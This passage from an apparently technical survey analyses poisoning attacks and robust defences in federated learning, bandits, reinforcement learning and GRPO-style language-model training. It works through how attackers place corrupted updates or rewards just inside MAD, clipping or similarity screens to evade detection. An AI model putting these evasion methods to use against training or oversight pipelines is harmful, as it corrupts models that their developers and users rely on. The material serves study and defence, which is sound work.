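| Plain average | 95.0% | 5.0 | 17.7 | 85.2 | 81.4 |
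| Coordinate-wise median | 94.6% | 8.0 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 6.9 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 7.7 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Clipped clustering | 94.1% | 4.6 | 23.6 | – | 80.1 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 11.3 | 34.1 | – | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | 8.3 | – | 7.4 |

Clipped clustering shortens long updates, splits the updates into two clusters and averages the larger one. FLAME discards updates that are too far from the current model, using a threshold that adapts to the data. The XFED attack made the model nearly useless under both defenses, but the model lost only 12 points under the coordinate-wise median. Mouri and colleagues explain that they designed the attack to avoid outlier detection. A filter averages every update it accepts, so an attack that passes can have its full effect, whereas the median limits the effect of any minority of updates.

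Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage to the median and the trimmed mean than XFED did, although it needs more information. The claim that XFED beats earlier attacks in almost all cases is therefore too strong for these older rules. Against the filters, XFED had a large lead. On the same task, 5% of participants were enough for it to break clipped clustering and FLAME.

FLTrust held up best. The server keeps a small trusted dataset (100 examples in these tests), computes its own update from it, and gives more weight to participants whose updates point the same way. Like a cutoff frozen on trusted data, FLTrust depends on how representative those data are. On a dataset of customer purchases, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when one class made up most of the trusted examples. Collecting any data centrally also goes against the purpose of federated learning.

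When no trusted data exist, Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum if attackers make up less than 20% of the participants. Their results suggest caution even near that limit. On the purchases data with 20% attackers, XFED lowered Multi-Krum's performance by 17 points when all 100 participants took part in every round, but by 40 points in a simulation where only some of 10,000 devices took part in each round.

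Using information from outside the group is also the only way to withstand a majority of attackers. MBZUAI's *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks*, a university news article, reports tests of a defence called Bant on heart recordings. When 60% of participants trained on flipped labels, Bant scored 0.956 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for an older defence called Zeno.

### When honest participants disagree

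All of these attacks keep malicious updates within the range of variation among honest ones, and honest updates in federated learning usually differ because participants hold different data. A children's hospital and a veterans' hospital see different patients, so their updates point in different directions even if neither makes a mistake. The server must set a wide cutoff to keep both, which also lets attackers make larger changes without being excluded.

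Suppose the random choice of training examples gives each parameter a standard deviation of 1, and lasting differences between participants' data add a standard deviation of 2. The combined standard deviation is √5, or 2.24. With 20 attackers among 100 participants, the permitted shift of 0.29 standard deviations then moves the parameter by 0.64 instead of 0.29. Baruch and colleagues saw a similar effect between tasks. They expected honest participants to disagree more on CIFAR-10 images than on handwritten digits, because the images are harder to classify. When every participant applied a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.1% to 82.4% on the digits.

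Robust rules can also do harm without any attackers. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which an odd number of honest participants each send 1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, but the median is 1 or −1 however many participants there are.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, with half the examples in one class, a quarter in the next, and so on. Most updates came from the two common classes, and the coordinate-wise median and Krum ignored the rest, so the model learned only two of the ten digits. A narrow cutoff would have the same problem, since updates from a rare class look like outliers. They think the median may be adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches, where the noise is close to normal.

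Uneven data also make an attack's effect harder to measure. Mouri and colleagues found that XFED lowered accuracy by fewer points when the participants' data differed more, but accuracy without an attack was already lower, so there was less to lose.

### Using history to expose small shifts

The shift in *A Little Is Enough* is hard to see in one round but obvious over hundreds, because honest noise changes direction and the shift does not. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a server has to use this information. If a rule looks only at the current round, a fraction ε of attackers can keep the model's error at or above a level proportional to

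ε × variance of the honest updates / curvature of the loss

no matter how long training continues. The bound covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

Their first remedy is momentum. Instead of sending its latest gradient, each participant sends a running average,

new momentum = (1 − β) × latest gradient + β × old momentum

If the noise is independent between rounds, momentum with β = 0.9 reduces its standard deviation to 23% of the original, and β = 0.99 reduces it to 7%. A constant shift stays the same size, so it becomes larger relative to the noise. Attackers who could hide a shift of 1.43 standard deviations without momentum can hide only 0.33 of the original standard deviation at β = 0.9. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with momentum converges under any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness.

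The proof assumes that all participants draw from the same data. Momentum reduces noise but not lasting differences between participants. In the example where those differences have a standard deviation of 2, momentum with β = 0.9 lowers the total standard deviation only from 2.24 to 2.01, so attackers can still shift their updates 90% as far without being flagged.

The second remedy, centred clipping, uses the previous round's combined update as a reference point. The server measures how far each new update lies from it. If the distance exceeds a radius τ, the server moves the update back towards the reference until the distance is τ, and then averages all the updates:

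clipped update = reference + min(1, τ/distance) × (update − reference)

Unlike Krum, centred clipping keeps some information from every participant, including honest ones with unusual data. Attackers who make up a fifth of the group can shift the average by at most a fifth of τ in one round. But clipping alone isn't enough. When Karimireddy and colleagues ran the attack from *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR-10 without momentum, accuracy dropped significantly under centred clipping too.

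Özfatura and colleagues later attacked the combination. Most earlier attackers placed their updates near the current honest average, which may be far from the reference point, so the server clipped them. An attacker who knows the learning rate can work out the reference point from the models the server sends out. Their attack places its updates near that point and shifts them at right angles to the previous direction of training, which keeps them inside the clipping radius. It reduced image classification accuracy by up to 33% and also worked against the trimmed mean.

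In one test with β = 0.9 and a small radius, the attackers' updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the reference, while the honest average had only 0.2. Screening by direction would therefore have made the honest updates look more suspicious. Momentum helps this attack because the reference changes slowly and the attackers' shifts stay aligned from round to round.

Özfatura and colleagues propose making the reference harder to predict by having the server divide the participants into groups and clip one group at a time, updating the reference after each. They report that this version resists their own attack and earlier ones, but an attacker who adapts to the grouping would be a harder test.

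Defences that rely on history also assume that the same participants stay malicious. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes momentum as the leading approach but warns that a participant who turns honest may keep sending updates distorted by its earlier misbehaviour. With β = 0.99, half of a bad gradient's influence remains after 69 rounds. If different participants can be malicious in every round, the lower bound proved by Karimireddy and colleagues applies to every method, including those that rely on history.

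### A two-step MAD rule on model behaviour

Some servers cannot inspect the updates at all, because encryption hides them. Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022), in *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*, assume that such a server can still give images to each participant's model and read the predictions. Their defence, DifFense, works as follows:

1. Start with a few validation images of one class and collect every model's predictions.
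2. Split the models into two clusters by their average predictions, then alter the images slightly to push the centres of the clusters apart. Repeat this several times.
3. Give each model in the smaller cluster a score equal to the distance between the two centres. Give each model in the larger cluster a score equal to twice that cluster's spread.
4. Repeat for the other classes, average each model's scores, and apply a MAD rule to the averages.

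More than half of the models may have the same score, which makes the ordinary MAD zero. Kim and colleagues therefore use two denominators. For models within one MAD of the median, the denominator is the MAD, so the rule never flags them. For the others, the denominator is a weighted average of the MAD and the median of the larger deviations, with weights equal to the share of models in each group. The rule flags a model if its deviation divided by this second denominator exceeds a threshold of 2 or 3.

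This avoids division by zero, but when the server tests only one class, the result depends only on the size of the smaller cluster. Suppose that cluster contains a share b of the models and their scores differ from the median by D. The ordinary MAD is zero, so the second denominator is b × D, and dividing D by it gives 1/b. At a cutoff of 3, the rule flags the smaller cluster whenever it contains less than a third of the models, however slight the difference between the clusters. The clustering step always produces two groups, so the rule could flag honest models in a round without attackers. If a third or more of the models are malicious, it flags none of them.

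Testing several classes should reduce the problem, because honest models may fall into different clusters for different classes and their average scores will vary. Kim and colleagues report that DifFense missed no attackers and kept the backdoor's average success rate below 4%. Their attackers disguised themselves by keeping their parameters close to the previous global model. This helps against rules that compare parameters, but not necessarily against one that compares predictions. An attacker who knew about the test could instead train the model to behave like honest ones on altered images. Mouri and colleagues did not test the XFED attack against DifFense.

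## Poisoned rewards in bandits and reinforcement learning

A system that learns by trial and error usually receives one reward at a time, for an action it chose itself, whereas a server in federated learning can compare many updates from the same round. Anyone who can alter the rewards can teach the system to prefer the wrong actions.

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. In a Markov decision process, each action also affects the next state, so the learner must weigh immediate rewards against later ones. It tries to maximise the return, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define as the sum of all rewards, with later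 rewards multiplied by higher powers of a discount factor γ. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action first.

### Why rewards are harder to screen than a fixed dataset

The normal size and spread of a reward depend on the state and the action. Suppose half of all rewards come from a steady action with a standard deviation of 1 and half from a volatile action with a standard deviation of 10, both with a mean of zero. The scaled MAD of the pooled rewards is 2.29, so a cutoff of 3 scaled MADs puts the limits at about ±6.9. The rule then flags 49% of the volatile action's unpoisoned rewards and practically none of the steady action's. Because the pooled limits are too wide for the steady action, an attacker who controls 10% of its rewards can shift their mean after screening by 0.86. The shift would be 0.36 if the limits were calculated from that action's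 rewards alone.

Using a separate cutoff for each state-action pair fixes this but leaves much less data for each cutoff. If 10,000 rewards are spread evenly over 100 pairs, each median and MAD is based on 100 values. An attacker who replaces 51 of one pair's rewards, about 0.5% of all rewards, controls a majority of that pair's values and can move its median anywhere.

The learner's choices make recovery harder. Suppose four of the first ten rewards from the best option are corrupted, and the attacker then stops. The corrupted share falls to 4% after 100 rewards if the learner keeps choosing that option, but stays at 40% if the option looks so bad that the learner abandons it.

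A median and MAD threshold can also do harm without an attacker. Suppose one option gives a reward of 100 with probability 2% and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 2. Its median and MAD are both zero, so the rule discards every reward of 100. The learner will then prefer an option that always gives 1. Similarly, if a robot completes a task after thousands of failures, the rule discards the reward for its first success as an outlier.

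### A screen that reverses two options

An attacker can exploit the screen even when each option has its own cutoff and plenty of data. Suppose two options have normally distributed rewards with means of 0.3 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker controls 10% of the better option's rewards and places them just inside the lower limit at a cutoff of 3. By the earlier calculation, this lowers the screened mean by 0.36 and the median by 0.14.

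| Estimate | Better option under attack | Other option | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened mean | −0.06 | 0 | Worse option |
| Screened mean, limits frozen on trusted data | About 0 | 0 | Nearly a tie |
| Median | 0.16 | 0 | Better option |

The screen discards none of the corrupted rewards, and the learner comes to prefer the worse option. Ranking the options by median reward still gives the correct order, even against a strong adversary, though the better option's lead shrinks to 0.05.

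The median is safe here only because the gap is large enough. If the attacker can also raise the other option's rewards, the two medians can move 0.28 closer together, which leaves a lead of 0.02. Ranking options by median can also give a different order from ranking them by mean. An option with exponential rewards and a mean of 1 has a median of 0.69, so a learner that compares medians will prefer an option with normally distributed rewards and a mean of 0.8.

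### Harmful rewards that look ordinary

In the two-option example, the corrupted rewards were near the limit. In simulations of a wireless network, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026, *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*) found that an attacker can do damage with much less unusual values. Their learner controls a transmitter and a panel of small elements that reflect radio signals towards users, and its reward is based on the users' total data rate.

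The attacker waits until the learner's estimated performance passes a threshold, then either reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. With the threshold at 1.8, scaling the rewards down suppressed learning more than inverting them did. Tashman and Cherkaoui explain that scaling consistently lowers the value of good actions, so the learner never has a reason to repeat them.

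A screen might miss an attacker who scales rewards down rather than inverting them. Suppose recent rewards have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Inverting a reward of 1.8 puts it more than eight standard deviations below the mean, but multiplying it by 0.6 gives 1.08, only about one standard deviation below. An action with a true reward of 1.2 now looks better than one with a true reward of 1.8, and neither recorded reward looks suspicious.

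Their defence clips each reward to the range from −2 to 2, then discards it if it is too many standard deviations from the running mean of accepted rewards. The first ten rewards, assumed to be clean, set the starting values. A reward of 1.08 would not look unusual even if the filter used the median and MAD instead of the mean and standard deviation.

The defence improved the average data rate under the inversion attack. Tashman and Cherkaoui show no test against scaling, even though scaling was the more harmful attack at one of their settings. The strictest cutoff they discuss, one standard deviation, would also be risky on steady, normally distributed rewards. It would discard 32% of the clean rewards at first. Because the filter recalculates its limits from the rewards it accepts, the limits would then keep tightening until it rejected almost everything.

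### When an attacker can force a chosen policy

Making a learner perform badly is easier than making it follow a particular policy. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows when an attacker can make a learner follow a particular policy in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features of the state and action.

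The attacker sees each state, action and reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attack succeeds if the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes and the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

To find out whether this is possible, one looks for an altered reward function that makes the target policy's action better than every alternative by as large a margin as possible. The comparison uses Q-values and covers every state that the target policy visits. The altered function must also meet two conditions:

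- It leaves the rewards for the target policy's own actions unchanged.
- It is linear in the same features, with weights below a fixed size.

This is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The attack is possible if and only if the largest margin is above zero.

Under the condition on the target policy's own rewards, the attacker changes a reward only when the learner departs from that policy. Any learner whose average regret tends to zero eventually departs from it rarely, so the attacker needs to change only a small fraction of the rewards.

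A one-step example shows how linearity can prevent the attack. Suppose two options have a single feature, equal to 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, and the reward is 0.6 times the feature, so the rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. An attacker who wants the learner to choose the first option must leave its reward at 0.3, which fixes the slope at 0.6 and the second option's reward at 0.6. Reporting a lower reward for the second option helps only briefly. A learner that fits one slope to all the rewards estimates a higher reward for the second option whenever that slope is positive, and each unaltered reward from the first option pulls the slope back towards 0.6, so the attacker has to keep altering rewards. If each option had its own feature, the attacker could lower the second option's reward without affecting the learner's estimate of the first.

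An attacker can defeat a median and MAD cutoff computed separately for each action, even when the corrupted share of all rewards tends to zero. Every reward the learner receives for an action the attacker wants it to avoid may be false. The median and MAD for that action are then computed only from the attacker's values.

Limiting the size of each reward change can help. In problems with a finite number of states and actions, an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ can succeed only if Δ exceeds a critical level that depends on the problem. Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed this, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues later recovered the result. Clipping rewards to a narrow range imposes a similar limit, but it may also remove differences between rewards that the learner needs.

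When the margin is positive, the attack works against any learner whose average regret tends to zero. When it isn't, "robust" means only that at least one standard learner resists attacks that use little corruption. The proof doesn't establish this for every standard learner.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their condition on three simulated control tasks. In Half-Cheetah, for example, the learner is meant to make a two-legged robot run forwards, while the attacker wants it to run backwards. The tasks are not linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to find features that make them approximately linear. Different training runs gave different features, so the same task could be classed as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The researchers collected 100 environments of each class and ran the attack for up to 20,000 episodes.

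| Task | Vulnerable: growth in the attack's cost slowed | Vulnerable: learner adopted the target policy | Robust: attack failed, judged by cost | Robust: attack failed, judged by policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The condition predicted the attack's success almost perfectly and its failure somewhat less well. In up to 12% of the environments classed as robust, the learner still adopted the target policy. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for the original, non-linear tasks. Since the classification depends on the features a training run happens to find, operators should be cautious about treating "robust" as a property of the task itself.

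The attacker may not need to know the problem in advance. In a two-stage attack, the attacker first estimates the necessary information from the learner's experience. The total manipulation is of order T^(3/4) for T episodes, so the average per episode halves each time T grows sixteenfold. This bound requires several further assumptions, including a particular type of learner. Another attack might still work if this one fails.

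### Bandits that tolerate corruption

Some bandit algorithms limit the effect of corruption through the way they choose options, without screening individual rewards. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) measured an attack by its corruption budget C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in that round. Their algorithm does not need C as an input. Its regret is close to an ordinary algorithm's when there is no corruption and rises in proportion to C when there is.

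The 2018 bound multiplies the amount of corruption, C, by a factor that grows as the gaps between options shrink. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) removed that factor, so corruption adds a term of order C times the number of options. Their algorithm never permanently drops an option, so one that looked bad because of early corruption can recover. According to Maity and Mitra, guarantees in this field usually include an extra term for the attacker's budget.

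Some loss of order C is unavoidable when the attacker has a budget of C. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the learner isn't told which is which. The attacker can report 0 for both during the first C rounds. The learner gets no information in those rounds, so its expected loss is about C/2.

These guarantees are most useful when the total corruption is small compared with the number of rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an attacker changes 10% of 10,000 rewards by up to 1, the total corruption can reach 1,000. With five options, the extra term is then of order 5,000, while a learner that chose the worst option every time would lose at most 10,000.

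Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2019) assumed Huber contamination. Their learner looks for the option with the highest median. More data does not remove the shift that the attacker causes in each median, so the learner cannot distinguish options whose medians are too close together.

In the two-option example, if the attacker corrupts only the better option, its median still leads by 0.16, and roughly 550 rewards from each option make that lead twice its standard error. If the attacker corrupts both options, the lead falls to 0.02, and reaching the same ratio takes about 37,000 rewards from each. With both options corrupted, no amount of data is enough if the true gap is below 0.28.

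### Q-learning with a robust average

In a Markov decision process, a corrupted reward also affects the estimated values of earlier states. Q-learning keeps a value estimate for each state-action pair. After each step, it moves the estimate for that pair towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

Maity and Mitra prove that an attacker who corrupts any fixed share of rewards can make these Q-value estimates arbitrarily wrong. In their example, one action pays d, another pays −d, and both have the same effect on what happens next. With probability ε, the attacker reports a large negative reward for the first action and an equally large positive one for the second. If d is 1 and ε is 1%, false rewards of ±999 shift each Q-value by 10 and make the worse action look better.

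The result shows that plain averaging is unsafe, but a simple screen would stop this attack. The honest rewards in state 1 are constant for each action, so their MAD is zero and any false value stands out. A careful attacker could avoid detection only in a problem with noisy rewards.

The robust version keeps every past reward for each state and action. At each step, it re-estimates the mean reward from this history with the clipped average described earlier and uses the result in place of the latest reward. It also caps the estimate itself, because the clipped average is accurate only with high probability and the proof requires the Q-values to stay bounded at all times.

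Let R be the largest size of an honest reward and T the number of rounds. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a starting error that fades quickly, the largest error in any Q-value is at most

R / ((1 − γ)^2.5 × √T) + R√ε / (1 − γ)

The first term shrinks with more data and matches the best known results without an attack, but the second does not shrink. The second term is √ε times the largest possible Q-value, R/(1 − γ). With 1% corruption, it is 10% of that maximum, which may be larger than the difference between a good action and a bad one.

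The guarantee also depends on assumptions that remove much of what makes rewards hard to screen:

- The learner knows ε, and the clipped average's limit of 1/16 still applies.
- A simulator provides a new reward for every state and action in every round, so the learner's choices do not affect what it observes.
- At every point in training, the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction ε of the rounds so far, which rules out a concentrated attack at the start.

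Maity and Mitra conjecture that the √ε term is unavoidable, as it is for data known only to have a finite variance. But if honest rewards are known to lie between −R and R, the learner can clip every reward to that range and take the ordinary average. Each corrupted reward is then off by at most 2R, so the average moves by at most 2εR. At 1% corruption, that is 0.02R, compared with 0.1R from the √ε formula. The more complicated filter is therefore mainly useful for heavy-tailed rewards, to which Maity and Mitra also extend their method.

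### Median filtering when the environment reacts

In performative reinforcement learning, deploying a policy changes the environment. A recommender system, for example, can change what its users like. The designers retrain after each deployment and hope to reach a stable policy, one that is the best response to the environment it creates.

Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, allow an attacker to alter the reward and the next state in a fraction ε of the recorded steps. Each recorded step contributes one gradient to the retraining. For the part of the gradient that depends on rewards, their filter handles each entry separately:

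1. Find the median of that entry over all the steps.
2. Keep the share 1 − ε of values closest to the median.
3. Average the values that remain.

Like the MAD rule, the filter ranks distances from the median, but it uses a fixed quota instead of a cutoff. It works for any ε below 50%, and its error does not depend on how large the false rewards are. Pollatos and colleagues prove that repeated retraining ends within a distance proportional to √ε of a stable policy, apart from errors that do not depend on ε. They measure distance by comparing how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. The proof requires that every state and action appears in the data often enough, that no batch exceeds the assumed share of corruption, and that the environment does not react too strongly to a change of policy.

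The coverage requirement is severe. Each recorded step gives a non-zero value only in the entry for its own state and action, so most values in each entry are zero and the median is usually zero too. If a state-action pair makes up less than a fraction ε of the steps, the filter as described discards every non-zero value for that pair, whether clean or corrupted. The experiment used an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, so there were 256 pairs, each accounting for 0.4% of the steps on average. With ε at 1%, the filter would remove all the information about a pair with average coverage.

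In that experiment, Pollatos and colleagues added random noise with a shifted mean to the corrupted rewards and sometimes replaced the next state. With plain averaging, the policy kept changing from one round of retraining to the next, and the changes grew with the size of the noise. With the filter, the size of the noise had almost no effect on these changes, although a larger ε made both methods worse.

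This supports the claim that huge false rewards do not destabilise the filtered version. But the published comparison measures how much the policy changed between rounds, not how much reward it earned, and a filter that discards useful information can also make a policy stable. The comparison also did not use noise designed to pass the filter.

### Training a learner against attackers

The defences above all use a fixed formula. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) instead trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to make good choices from poisoned histories. It reads a record of past choices and rewards and predicts the best next choice. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it learns about a new problem only from that record, and an attacker can mislead it by altering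 the rewards in the record.

The researchers first trained the network on many clean problems. They then ran 200 problems at once, each with its own attacker. The attackers learned to lower the true reward the network earned and were penalized for changes above a budget. Meanwhile, the network learned to predict the best choice despite the attack. The researchers had to supply the correct choices during this training.

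The main test used bandits with five options, whose average rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The reward noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, and the attacker altered each reward with probability 40%. The table gives the average total regret over 500 rounds, which would be about 167 for random choice. Thompson sampling and UCB are standard bandit methods that try uncertain options more often.

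| Method | Attacker trained against this method | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Network without adversarial training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB with a trimmed mean | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

At this level of contamination, a robust average cannot do well on its own, because the median can move by 0.97 standard deviations, or 0.29 here, and the best two options differ by only 0.17 on average. The network can do better because it has learned what these problems usually look like. For instance, if an option's rewards form one group around 0.8 and another around −1.2, only the first group is consistent with an average between 0 and 1. Sasnauskas and colleagues also attribute much of the gain to this kind of prior knowledge.

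Prior knowledge of attacks is less reliable. The trained network did slightly worse than every other method under the random attack, which it had not seen in training. An adaptive attacker, a second transformer that took the learner's past choices into account, raised the network's regret to 88.1, about the same as the 85.1 of UCB with a trimmed mean. Training the network against adaptive attackers lowered that regret to 37.1 but raised its regret without an attack to 21.3.

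Replacing 30% of the correct training answers with the second-best option also raised regret under attack, from 24.2 to 41.2.

The advantage was smaller in a problem with several states, where the learner moved around a 5 × 5 grid to find the more valuable of two goals. When each method faced attackers trained against it, the adversarially trained network earned an average reward of 242, compared with 229 for an ordinary policy-gradient method. The ordinary method needed 100 episodes of practice on each new grid, while the network adapted within one. When there was no attack, adversarial training reduced the network's reward from 307 to 267. Sasnauskas and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, so the evidence for this defence covers only the attackers they trained.

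## Outlying and manipulated rewards in language model training

A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so its trainers cannot collect many rewards for one action, unlike the learners in the previous section. Instead, they often compare the rewards for several responses to the same prompt. These rewards come from an automatic checker, such as a program that compares a maths answer with the known solution, or from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which responses people prefer. Both make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to cause more of them.

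### How GRPO scores a group of responses

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes G responses to a prompt, often 8 or 16, and the checker or reward model scores each one. A response's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. Advantages of larger magnitude have a stronger effect. An advantage is an ordinary z-score, so an extreme reward can inflate the standard deviation and mask itself, as 1000 did in the sample of eight numbers at the start.

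Suppose G − 1 honest rewards have mean m and variance v, and one extreme reward is m + D. The group mean is m + D/G, which leaves the extreme reward D(G − 1)/G above it. The group variance is

(G − 1)v/G + (G − 1)D²/G²

As D grows, the second term dominates and the standard deviation approaches D√(G − 1)/G. Dividing by it brings the extreme reward's advantage toward √(G − 1) and every honest response's advantage toward −1/√(G − 1). The difference between any two honest advantages shrinks to zero, because it equals the difference between their rewards divided by the standard deviation.

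Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. The ceiling on advantages limits how strongly training reinforces the extreme response, but they emphasize that the model stops learning which of the other responses were better.

### A group of eight

Suppose seven responses have honest rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, and an attacker controls the eighth reward. If the attacker sets it to 0.8 or more, the group's median is 0.45 and its scaled MAD is 0.297, so a cutoff of 3.5 scaled MADs puts the upper limit at 1.488.

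| Eighth reward | Its robust z-score | Its advantage | Advantage of the 0.1 response | Advantage of the 0.5 response | Advantage of the 0.7 response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 1.2 | 1.53 | −1.53 | 0.22 | 1.09 |
| 1.48 | 3.47 | 2.34 | −1.08 | −0.09 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 32 | 2.64 | −0.47 | −0.35 | −0.28 |

In a group of eight responses, a reward of 10 gets almost the largest possible advantage, √7 or 2.65, and makes the advantages of all seven honest responses negative. Training then discourages the best honest response, which has a reward of 0.7, 60% as strongly as the one with a reward of 0.1. A MAD rule easily flags the 10. Dropping it gives the other seven their correct advantages, which range from −1.5 to 1.5.

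The reward of 1.48 passes the screen and gets an advantage of 2.34, which is 89% of what a reward of 10 would get without the screen. It also makes the advantage of the response with reward 0.5 slightly negative. Clipping a reward of 10 to the limit does no better than letting the 1.48 through, because the clipped reward gets an advantage of 2.35.

The attacker does not need to hit the limit precisely. A reward of 1.2 has a robust z-score of 2.5 and gets an advantage of 2.16. A cutoff of 2 would lower the limit to 1.04, but a reward just below that would still get an advantage of 1.98. With only eight values, that cutoff would also flag many unmanipulated rewards.

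Dividing by the standard deviation makes tiny manipulations powerful too. If seven responses score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65. This also happens by accident when a reward model scores equally good responses slightly differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, point out that GRPO magnifies such noise until it looks like a real difference in quality. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a learned reward, leaving out the division raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference on maths problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards.

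Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The reward of 0.51 then has an advantage of less than 0.01. But the advantage no longer has a ceiling, so a reward of 10 in the group of eight has an advantage of 8.4. Omitting the division is therefore safer when something else limits the rewards, such as a scale with a fixed maximum.

### Replacing the mean with the median

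Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, puts the median and the raw MAD into the formula:

advantage = (reward − median) / (MAD + a tiny constant)

The constant in the denominator only prevents division by zero. Kim was trying to reduce noise in small groups and did not have an attacker in mind. Groups are kept small because generating responses takes a lot of compute, but with only two or four responses per prompt, one lucky response can raise the mean enough to give a decent response a negative advantage. Kim compared small groups with groups of 128 responses to the same prompts and found that advantages had the wrong sign less often with the median than with the mean. When Kim deliberately reversed the signs of 5% of advantages during training, accuracy fell by about four percentage points.

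MC-GRPO generates one extra response per group so that the number of responses is odd. The response with the median reward then has an advantage of zero, so the trainer can leave it out of the update, which is the slowest part of training. The table shows the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Method | 2 responses per update | 4 responses | 8 responses |
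|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.9% | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| GRPO with one extra response, least informative one dropped | 79.7% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| MC-GRPO | 83.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 79.2% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Dr. GRPO with the median | 85.4% | 86.4% | 87.3% |

The median clearly helps in small groups, and the second row suggests that the extra response does not explain the gain. The size of the gain in the smallest setting is less certain, because Kim's tables are inconsistent about whether the median method generated three or four responses there. The evidence for the MAD is much weaker. According to Kim, the Dr. GRPO runs did not normalise the advantages, and the version with the median alone did best at every group size.

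The MAD also makes the formula dangerous under attack, because nothing limits an outlier's advantage. In the group of eight, the raw MAD is 0.20, so a reward of 1.48 has an advantage of 5.15 and a reward of 10 has an advantage of 47.75. The honest responses keep their correct order and spacing. GRPO-style training stops raising a response's probability once it has risen by a set fraction, so an advantage of 48 has less than 48 times the effect of an advantage of 1, but it can still dominate the first steps.

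Groups of three are the most fragile. Their MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighboring rewards, so two similar rewards are enough to magnify the third's advantage. With rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1, the advantages are −1, 0 and 9.

Li, Tian and colleagues prove that subtracting a robust centre from every reward and dividing the results by a common scale cannot both limit an outlier's advantage and preserve the differences among the honest responses. The advantage grows without bound if the outlier does not affect the scale, but the differences vanish if the scale grows enough to contain the outlier.

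### Bounding the credit

Their solution, RoVR-GSPO, bends the rewards before dividing. It modifies GSPO, a relative of GRPO that works with the probability of a whole response instead of each token, the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time. For the rewards, it works as follows:

1. Divide the group's rewards into blocks and find a Huber-type centre for each block.
2. Combine these centres into a single reference value, using a corrected median that varies less on clean data than the plain one.
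3. Replace each reward's distance u from the reference with u/√(1 + (u/κ)²), which is close to u when u is small and never exceeds κ in size.
4. Divide the results by their root mean square to get the advantages.

The table below compares the methods on the group of eight, using the plain median as the reference for RoVR-GSPO to keep the arithmetic simple. Each cell gives the advantage of the eighth response and, in brackets, the gap between the advantages of the 0.7 and 0.1 responses.

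| Method | Eighth reward 0.8 | Eighth reward 1.48 | Eighth reward 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.53 (2.62) | 2.34 (1.49) | 2.64 (0.19) |
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.35 (0.60) | 0.95 (0.60) | 8.40 (0.60) |
| Median and raw MAD | 1.75 (3.00) | 5.15 (3.00) | 47.75 (3.00) |
| Bounded credit, κ = 1 | 1.51 (2.61) | 2.28 (1.82) | 2.50 (1.44) |
| Bounded credit, κ = 0.3 | 1.38 (2.54) | 1.63 (2.38) | 1.67 (2.34) |

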